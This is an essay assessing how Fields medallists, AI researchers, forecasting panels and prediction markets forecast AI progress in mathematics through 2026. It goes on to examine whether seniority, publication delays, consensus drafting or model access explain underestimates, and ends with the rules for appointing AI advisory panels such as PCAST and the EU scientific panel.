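Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a model may reason at length and run Python code. The model then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can find an answer that somebody already knows, without requiring a proof or a new idea.

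When Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. Eleven months later the best single run solved 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The record was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's newest model scored 98% on the research-level tier that month.

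Part of the jump from 40% to 94% probably came from repairs to the test. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and in June Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42%. If a third of the old problems were unanswerable, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, and a model that scored 40% had already solved about 60% of the solvable problems. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that the models then available would score below 70% however many attempts they made. It judged about 20% of the problems to be beyond them and allowed for errors in another 10%, but many of the problems in that 20% may also have been faulty.

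OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see most of it, so one might suspect that its models were trained on the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had kept back. On the fourth tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

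### What the medallists expected

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, reviewed some of the FrontierMath problems before the benchmark's launch. He suggested that, in the near term, the only way to solve them was to combine a semi-expert, a modern AI and algebra packages (Best of AI, *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike*, 2024, summarising a news report). He was right about the packages, since Epoch AI lets models use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. But the models needed no semi-expert, and 13 months after the launch they were solving two fifths of the problems. His forecast was partly right if "near term" meant one year, and wrong if it meant two.

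Around the same time, Epoch AI asked Tao and two other medallists, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, when AI might do research on its own. None of them said it would never happen. Borcherds thought AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", and recalled strong chess players who had been sure that computers would soon stop improving. Tao thought unassisted AI research was very unlikely within three to four years, because mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working alongside AI, but he said a huge investment might achieve full automation within a decade.

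Tao's doubts were about training data. Many research areas have only a dozen or so relevant papers, and mathematicians publish their best proofs but not their failed attempts, so models had little chance to learn from mistakes. Epoch AI pointed out that developers could get around this by rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that reach correct answers, as OpenAI had done with o1. None of the mathematicians had mentioned this method, which companies went on to rely on heavily. The medallists understood the difficulty of the mathematics very well, but a development in machine learning overturned the forecast.

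### Dates for a famous problem

Most forecasts about unsolved problems refer to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

Todd reports that AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. The date in the 2023 survey was about 2050, so it moved later despite a year of rapid progress in AI. Borcherds, a pure mathematician in his sixties, expected a harder achievement about 20 years sooner than these much younger specialists expected this one.

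In 2025, LEAP asked its experts about an even easier event, in which AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps to solve one. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, put the chance of a breakthrough in mathematics by December 2027 at 7%.

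These forecasts have different deadlines, which makes 2040 look much bolder than 2054. To compare them, suppose that a forecaster who gives probability $P(T)$ for a period of $T$ years thinks the event equally likely in every year. The probability for a shorter period $t$ is then

$$P(t) = 1 - \left(1 - P(T)\right)^{t/T}$$

The surveyed researchers' forecast implies about a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and the LEAP experts' about 13%. The three forecasts were close together and all poor, with Brier penalties of about 0.86 for the researchers and Todd and 0.76 for LEAP. The assumption behind these figures is generous to the forecasters, because anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have put less of the probability in the early years.

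AI went from solving hard problems with known answers to producing "genuinely novel insights" in less than a year. Todd and many mathematicians had reasonably expected a longer gap.

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores were also too low. The median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but models passed that score a year early. The AI Digest volunteers, however, forecast the score for the end of 2025 almost exactly.

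Traders on a prediction market did fairly well. By July 2025 they gave a 57% chance that AI would score at least 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, with 2026 the most likely single year, as copied in Mantic's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*. That forecast's penalty is 0.18. Forecasters could also be too optimistic. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters, and the answer was no.

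Todd blames part of his error on misreading how benchmark scores grow. A forecaster can correct for this by tracking the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. From November 2024 to the end of 2025, the odds on FrontierMath rose from 1/49 (a score of 2%) to 2/3 (40%), a factor of 33 in 13 months. Nine more months at that rate gives 88% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But how good a baseline this trend provides depends on the starting point. Starting from December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, gives about 53%.

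Outside the surveys, Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called it "pure fantasy". Calculating a Brier penalty for Schmidt would require his exact words and deadline, but on Todd's account Schmidt was right and Marcus was wrong.

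### Eleven weeks in 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A week later OpenAI announced that up to 10,000 AI agents, working for about 88 hours, had solved one by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

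The forecast in Brown's remark is the most striking in the record because the people who made it had access to the model. But the remark came after the event, from a company that had reason to want to look surprised.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University then said that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year using AI tools on closely related problems, and that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of that work before publication. The dispute matters a great deal for credit but barely affects the scoring, because LEAP's question counted substantial help from AI.

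On 6 October OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean came with 42% of the manuscripts. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, and very roughly estimate the average computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000.

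The model made no reported progress on the other nine tenths of the problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt had argued on a podcast, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", superb in some areas and weak in others, for a long time. The model's 9% success rate on famous problems fits that description, although hardly any human mathematician could match it.

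On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. djbinder (2026) concludes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that frontier systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

| Who | When | Forecast | Outcome |
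|---|---|---|---|
| Terence Tao | November 2024 | FrontierMath needs a semi-expert working with AI "in the near term" | Models alone at 40% by end of 2025 |
| Tao | About the same time | Unassisted research very unlikely within 3–4 years | AI solves set problems unaided; wider research open |
| Richard Borcherds | About the same time | AI overtakes people at research in about 10 years | Already ahead on set problems; wider research open |
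| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Famous unsolved problem by about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest volunteers | From end of 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Prediction market | By July 2025 | 57% chance of 80% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | Happened by September 2026 |
| Eric Schmidt | July 2025 | Major advances in mathematics | Happened |
| Gary Marcus | In reply | "Pure fantasy" | Wrong |
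| Todd | From August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026; 7% chance of a breakthrough by December 2027 | 94% and a breakthrough, both by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030; 60% chance of a Millennium problem by 2040 | 94% and a solved problem, both by September 2026 |
| LEAP public | 2025 | 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI staff | September 2026 | No Millennium problem solved | One solved within a week |

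### How fair the contest was

The groups answered different questions, so the table can rank them only roughly. "Substantially assist" is much easier than "solve", and "overtake humans at research" is harder than either. Whether Tao's second forecast was wrong depends on what counts as research. If research means settling questions that someone else has posed, AI did it unaided in less than two years. If it includes choosing the questions and building the theories around them, his forecast has not yet been proved wrong. Regardless of these distinctions, people expected AI to take longer to succeed at mathematics than it did, apart from a few enthusiasts and the traders.

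These dozen failures are not independent, because one burst of progress settled nearly all of the forecasts. Together, the forecasts provide about as much information as one or two separate questions would.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the work. A company can reward a model for millions of correct answers, or run thousands of agents on one problem and keep only what passes the checker. Checking the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours. Software shares some of this advantage because programmers can test code by running it, and forecasters underestimated progress there too. They were too optimistic about AI folding laundry and helping novices in a biology laboratory, where each attempt is slow and no program can immediately check whether it worked. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasts about medicine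 or employment will be wrong by as much as those about mathematics.

### What the 25 medallists dispute

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, which makes it the closest thing to a senior body's statement on the subject. It bluntly advised policymakers, "Don't believe the hype," because, The Next Web reported, technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. Companies do have that incentive, but the advice was still poor guidance for the next three months.

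By September the tone had changed. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, including Peter Scholze, who had also endorsed the Leiden text. The declaration opens by acknowledging that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. An official who took the headline "25 medallists decry AI" as expert doubt about capability would conclude the opposite of what the medallists wrote.

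The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sign that understanding had advanced, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. They fear that if AI companies quickly produce true-or-false verdicts, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, solving a problem will no longer indicate understanding and students will lose the training that hard problems gave them.

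Some mathematicians disagree. Gowers did not sign and explained why on his blog. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that ideas of understanding have always changed, and that the classification of finite simple groups already runs to more pages than one person can absorb. Nguyen's employer builds these systems, but his example is a good one. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas, and sees that as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI too.

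The declaration gives no dates or probabilities, so it gets no score as a forecast. But the signatories name a standard that could be checked later, which is whether a result has a textbook account that a graduate student can study. In five years it should be possible to count how many of the 372 results have such an account and check whether people or machines wrote it.

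## Whether seniority is what causes the errors

Fields medallists, ordinary AI researchers and an expert panel nearly all expected AI to progress more slowly in mathematics than it did, so the medallists' eminence probably doesn't explain their errors. Senior bodies have mostly underestimated AI, but it is hard to attribute this to seniority because committees differ from crowds of forecasters in many other ways. A committee works slowly and has to agree on a text, its members have rarely seen the newest models, and its sponsor may have asked about jobs rather than AI progress.

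To show that seniority causes the errors, somebody would have to ask senior and junior people the same questions on the same day and under the same rules. Other fields have better tests, but the closest in AI is AI Impacts' comparison of its respondents by citations and by years in the field. It showed no significant difference in the dates they forecast, but the groups were too small to rule out a gap of several years.

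### Status among biologists and economists

In 2010 the ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in medicine, epidemiology, biosecurity and ecology (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011, *Expert Status and Performance*). The participants introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on test questions. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating the others gave them. Each participant then answered five to ten factual questions in their own field. The researchers had taken the answers from sources such as unpublished experiments. The participants then looked at one another's estimates, discussed them and answered again in private.

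Workshop participants agreed closely on who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated with colleagues' ratings at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most people were strangers and had spoken for about a minute. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. None of the 12 correlations between status and accuracy, two for each workshop, was statistically significant.

Higher-status people did give slightly more accurate final answers in five of the six workshops. The average correlation between status and accuracy, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18, which would account for roughly 3% of the differences in accuracy. This advantage is tiny and may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if status made people less accurate. Among 13 frog ecologists, those with higher status gave slightly worse answers at first and better ones after the discussion, mainly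 because several of the most experienced people improved substantially after hearing the others.

These were questions about facts, and forecasting takes other skills too. But Burgman has said that forecasting experiments run for the US intelligence service gave the same result. According to the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*, five research groups worked on the experiments independently, and all five found that experience, publications and status did not predict accuracy.

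In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested how well academics could forecast the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online did a dull button-pressing task under 18 arrangements, such as various rates of pay or a donation to charity. The 208 economists and psychologists who made forecasts saw the results for three arrangements and predicted the other 15. The average individual was off by about 8%, while the average of all 208 forecasts was off by 5% and beat 96% of the individuals.

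In DellaVigna and Pope's survey, full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. Having written a paper on the type of incentive in question made no difference. The least-cited third of academics made the best forecasts, although the academics had expected their most-cited colleagues to do best. More citations went with significantly worse forecasts when DellaVigna and Pope looked at citations alone, but no measure was significant when they analysed rank, citations and field together, so the safe conclusion is that prominence didn't help. Busy professors may have given the survey less thought, but the highly cited ones did not rush through it.

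The experts beat MBA students and online workers at forecasting how much effort people would make, but not at ranking the 15 arrangements from best to worst. So training helped with some questions, but distinction beyond that brought no measurable improvement. In the 2022 AI tournament, experts were likewise far ahead of the public overall.

### Famous political experts

The best-known evidence against eminent forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock's work before the tournaments. Over almost 20 years he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 people whose work involved judging politics or the economy. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that, for each question, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

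*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. The better forecasters differed from the rest in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea everywhere and often called things certain or impossible, while "foxes" drew on many sources and doubted themselves more. Gardner and Tetlock put the point of diminishing returns from expertise at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and called the added value of doctorates, tenured chairs and Nobel Prizes "disconcertingly close to zero".

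Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, summarised the study's finding on fame as "More famous = less accurate". But fame meant public attention, which broadcasters and editors tend to give to people who sound sure of themselves, so overconfidence may have caused both the fame and the errors. Academies elect people for their research, and most of their members are unknown to the public. The finding therefore applies much better to the few professors and executives whom journalists call for quotes about AI than to a committee.

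The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*. He argued that Tetlock avoided questions experts would have found stupid, and so left out most of what they agreed on and tested them only where they disagreed. That defends economists well on tariffs, but it is a weak defence of panels on AI, because the pace of AI progress is the kind of contested question Tetlock asked. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that the experts were anonymous and had nothing to win, so Tetlock's study shows how they usually forecast but gives little evidence of how well they could.

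### What happens when a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this on American life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They classed 12,935 researchers, about 5% of the profession, as elite because they had exceptional funding, citations or patents, or belonged to the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Medicine. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They compared 3,076 small research areas that had lost an elite researcher with 31,142 similar areas whose elite researcher was still alive.

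After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area than they otherwise would have, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, newcomers had made up for the loss. They mostly came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They seem to have stayed out earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and the stars had not usually kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

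This shows that eminent people affect what others are willing to try, but not that they were wrong about the future of their fields. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies have found little support for the claim that older scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly, and they warn against applying their own results to fields organised differently. If the effect did carry over to committees, a junior member might hesitate to contradict a Nobel laureate, but nobody has tested that on an AI panel.

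### Evidence that ages while a committee writes

Senior bodies also publish late. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every $T$ months, then by the time a committee publishes evidence that is $d$ months old, task length has grown by a factor of

$$m = 2^{d/T}$$

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for task length, about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length doubles five times during an 18-month study, a 32-fold increase. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it grows about sixfold.

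| Age of the evidence at publication | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 | 32 |

At the pace METR recorded between March 2025 and November 2026, if a committee had written down "about an hour" at the start and published that figure 18 months later, the figure would have been too low by a factor of about 20.

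Committees revise their drafts, so the delay that matters is between the last serious revision and publication, which may be a few months of review and sign-off. The National Academies' committee on work, for example, changed its plans when ChatGPT appeared. Even a short delay can leave a report out of date. OpenAI's o3 results came out between the final draft of Yoshua Bengio's safety report and its release.

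AI that can complete tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The correction matters most for progress before 2025, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by then.

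A delay between writing and publication would damage a report by 25-year-olds as badly as one by academicians. One can separate the effects of delay and seniority by scoring a panel's statements against what other forecasters believed on the day the panel stopped writing. If the panel does as well as those forecasters, delay is to blame. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because people who publish quickly also make errors, as the experts on the LEAP panel did when they forecast the time horizon for the end of 2026.

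### A sentence that ten people can sign

Suppose half of a ten-member committee thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will do some job within three years, and the other half thinks 80%. The average is 60%, which the US intelligence scale calls "likely". The members at 40% can't sign "likely", because they think the event probably won't happen. All ten can sign "AI may be able to do this job within three years", but nobody can score that sentence for accuracy.

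Consensus drafting explains well why recent panels made so few forecasts. It explains less well why they underestimated the pace of progress, unless cautious members could block a sentence more easily than bold ones could. That may be so, since reviewers ask for evidence and a claim of rapid change needs more of it.

Discussion itself can make forecasts more accurate. In Burgman's workshops, average accuracy improved after discussion every time, and the group average was generally at least as good as the best-regarded person in the room. In the US intelligence tournament, Tetlock and colleagues found that people working in teams or prediction markets did about 10% better than people working alone. In both cases, though, forecasters kept their own numbers, which the organisers then combined, so no one had to agree on wording.

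An academy could find out how drafting affects its forecasts by asking each member for private probabilities before the first draft and comparing them with the published text. The drafting procedure would be at fault if the members' numbers were accurate but the report was vague, and not if the numbers were already too low. Some of this evidence may already exist, since Bengio and two other leaders of senior panels answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey and could release their answers. For now, the best clue is that researchers who answered that survey, without having to compromise with anyone, still underestimated AI progress in software and mathematics.

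### Models that outsiders have not seen

Most academics get access to a new model when the public does. METR's staff sometimes get access earlier, but they publish time horizons only for public models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and several well-known models had no time horizon listed when METR updated the page in May 2026.

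Letting one group see inside a company does not let everyone else judge the evidence. In October 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. A government panel reading the published version has to trust METR's judgement, and METR's staff were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

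The advantage of early access is probably modest over longer periods. If a company has a model four months before releasing it (an invented figure), insiders have a model that can handle tasks 2.2 times as long as the public's can, at METR's current rate of growth. That matters a great deal for a forecast about next quarter, but it can't explain why researchers expected AI to first solve a famous mathematical problem almost 30 years later than it did. That solution surprised even the OpenAI staff who had the model.

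If access explains the errors, company staff of any age should forecast better than outsiders on questions due within a few months, and their advantage should shrink for later deadlines. LEAP's organisers could check this, because its industry and university members answer the same questions. If the cause is seniority, the gap should instead be between senior and junior people within each group.

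### Straight lines and old curves

People find it hard to judge something that keeps doubling. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. If it was doubling every seven months, it had been about half an hour seven months earlier. A forecaster who drew a straight line through those two points would have added half an hour every seven months and predicted 2.4 hours for November 2026. One who assumed the doubling would continue would have predicted 7.2 hours, which is still well short of METR's result.

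METR fitted a straight line and a doubling curve to results from 2019 to early 2025, and the doubling curve fitted far better. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because the data had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the early part of such a curve greatly change its ceiling.

LEAP's members show traces of this mistake in their dates for eight-hour tasks. The table compares those dates with curves and straight lines that start from the 1.5 hours of spring 2026:

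| Method or group | Date for eight hours at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | February 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | September 2027 |
| Median superforecaster | 2028 |
| Straight line, from the faster recent growth | March 2029 |
| Median expert | 2030 |
| Straight line, from the slower long-run growth | May 2031 |
| Median member of the public | 2037 |

The experts' date falls between the two straight lines, years after either curve, but they may not have extended a line at all. Someone who expects data or electricity to run short could reach 2030 by sound reasoning, and we can't tell from the medians which experts did. The organisers could test whether respondents misread the curve by showing half of them the past results on an ordinary scale and the other half the same results on a logarithmic one, where steady doubling looks straight. Any difference between the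 halves would come from that misreading, and the organisers could see whether it was larger among senior members. Academic distinction can't explain why members of the public gave the latest date by far.

Forecasters can also be slow to accept that a trend has changed speed. Tetlock and colleagues report that reacting too little to news did more damage in the intelligence tournament than reacting too much. This finding fits the LEAP experts' forecast for the end of 2026, which followed METR's older trend.

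Forecasters who believe in the curve can still be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) writes that he had thought it plausible that models would reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes. He estimated that task length was doubling around every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but by less than he had thought plausible.

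Ajeya Cotra of METR overcorrected in the other direction. In January 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours half the time, and Cotra forecast that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A model released in February scored about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecast was much too conservative, and guessed more than 100 hours instead. Extending METR's November figure at its current growth rate gives about 35 hours for the end of December, which is within Cotra's January range. METR had moved to harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but it still shows that people who follow these numbers professionally can be wrong in either direction within two months.

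### An answer about jobs to a question about models

A committee asked about AI's capability may answer about its impact, and the two can differ greatly. METR gives three reasons why an AI that completes eight-hour tasks can't replace someone who works eight-hour days. A new recruit could do the tasks without knowing the firm. Nearly all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and an automatic check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

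This confusion probably explains part of the difference between reports, since Congress had asked the National Academies' committee about work. It can't explain low forecasts for FrontierMath or time horizons, which don't depend on wages or on how quickly firms buy software. Researchers, superforecasters and the public all guessed too low on such questions.

The clearest test would be to ask each panel member to forecast both a named benchmark and employment, and to score the two forecasts separately. Being right about the benchmark and cautious about employment would not count as an error. If a senior member's benchmark forecast were too low and junior colleagues' forecasts were not, that would be evidence that seniority causes the errors.

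AI Digest's mostly junior volunteers forecast the 2025 benchmark results very well, which is one piece of evidence that seniority causes the errors. But the volunteers were enthusiasts, and no senior group answered the same questions. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey did worse, even though half of them were also new to their area.

### Slow adoption as a defence

A panel that says little about dates may serve a government well enough if the economy takes decades to absorb new technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it does in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate invention, meaning new methods such as language models, from innovation, meaning products built on them, and from adoption, meaning people's decisions to use those products. Each stage can move only so fast, and a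 new method changes the economy only after passing through all three. They call AI "normal" even though they expect it to transform the economy, because they think this will take decades, as it did with electricity.

Work inside the AI companies gives them some support. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work at 80% success and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

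The gap is real, but Naam's figures probably exaggerate it. The 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, and METR's own 27 hours, from November, is for 50% success, so the length at 80% must be shorter. Anthropic may be ahead of the other two but has released no comparable data, an objection Naam discusses. Still, METR's new tests also suggest a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

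The economic record so far also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI has had no large effect on national output or employment, and the clearest sign of harm is still the relative fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public alike thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much as it did in 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same kinds of people had also agreed that AI would take many years to solve famous mathematical problems.

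Revenue is the main evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. By the end of 2025, the leading AI companies were earning nearly twice what even the AI Digest volunteers had forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that buying a subscription is easier than reorganising a hospital around it. But their timescale makes the theory hard to test yet, because an effect that starts tiny and doubles every year would also be hard to see at first. Suppose AI added 0.1% to output in one year and the effect doubled annually. It would be 0.4% two years later and 3.2% after five. The evidence to date favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but a few years of little effect on output would not prove them right.

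In any case, slow adoption only defends what panels say about the economy. It doesn't excuse a panel that called AI "very far" from human abilities or treated the limits of this year's biology tools as lasting, or apply to harms that don't depend on firms adopting AI. A ministry planning to retrain clerks may have years to adjust, even if its advisers underestimated the models. The agency that protects hospitals from hackers has much less time, because an attacker can use a new capability the week it appears.

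## Choosing and weighting the members of an advisory panel

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) for a report on the dangers that leave a government least time to adjust. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), PCAST will assess AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The quality of PCAST's advice will depend on who sits on the council and how its members combine their opinions. Governments have detailed rules about who may sit on such panels, but hardly any about how to combine members' opinions.

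### Six sets of rules

President Trump re-established PCAST by executive order in January 2025 (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Federal Register, 2025). The council has at most 24 members. Apart from a few officials, they must be "distinguished individuals" and representatives from outside the federal government, with diverse perspectives and expertise. The order has no rule on conflicts of interest. The council lapses after two years unless the president extends it, which he did in September 2025.

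Trump named the first 13 members of his second-term PCAST in March 2026. Almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company (Jacob Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026). The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist. Of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists and two were chief executives.

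Members like these can find out what unreleased models can do, which most academics can't. But they will also assess products that their own companies build or supply with chips, and chief executives usually hear about test results from someone else. Most industry members of earlier councils were heads of research or chief technology officers, who are closer to the work. The White House said more members would follow.

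The general American law on such bodies is the Federal Advisory Committee Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022). It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and bars special interests and the appointing authority from inappropriately influencing its advice. Committees must normally meet in public, and they expire after two years unless renewed. An official reviews each committee every year to see whether it is carrying out its purpose. The review could also consider whether past advice proved right, but the Act does not require this. Several courts have declined to rule on what "fairly balanced" means, so agencies largely decide for themselves.

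Committees of the National Academies are exempt from most of this and instead follow the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. The Academy must announce its appointees with short biographies, let the public comment, and do its best to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless it decides that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly discloses it. Federal agencies may not use the advice of a committee that breaks these rules.

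The rules have not always worked. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, wrote that nine of the 19 people behind a 2011 Academies report on pain relief reportedly had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on it (POGO 2021). Ashley Taylor reports in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the Academies began printing authors' conflicts in the reports themselves in 2017. Disclosure helps readers spot a bought opinion but not an honest mistake, and most of the errors about AI look honest. Britain's research council chose Lighthill in 1972 because he came from outside AI, but he still misjudged handwriting recognition.

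The European Union has the strictest rule on company ties. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, throughout their two-year terms. Members must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the European Commission publishes the declarations. The Commission looks for "up-to-date" expertise, a term that the American and UN texts don't use. It must appoint one to three people from each member state where suitable candidates apply, and at least four fifths of the panel must come from the EU and its close partners.

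Former company staff may join the panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. It also lists Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who helped METR build its RE-Bench test.

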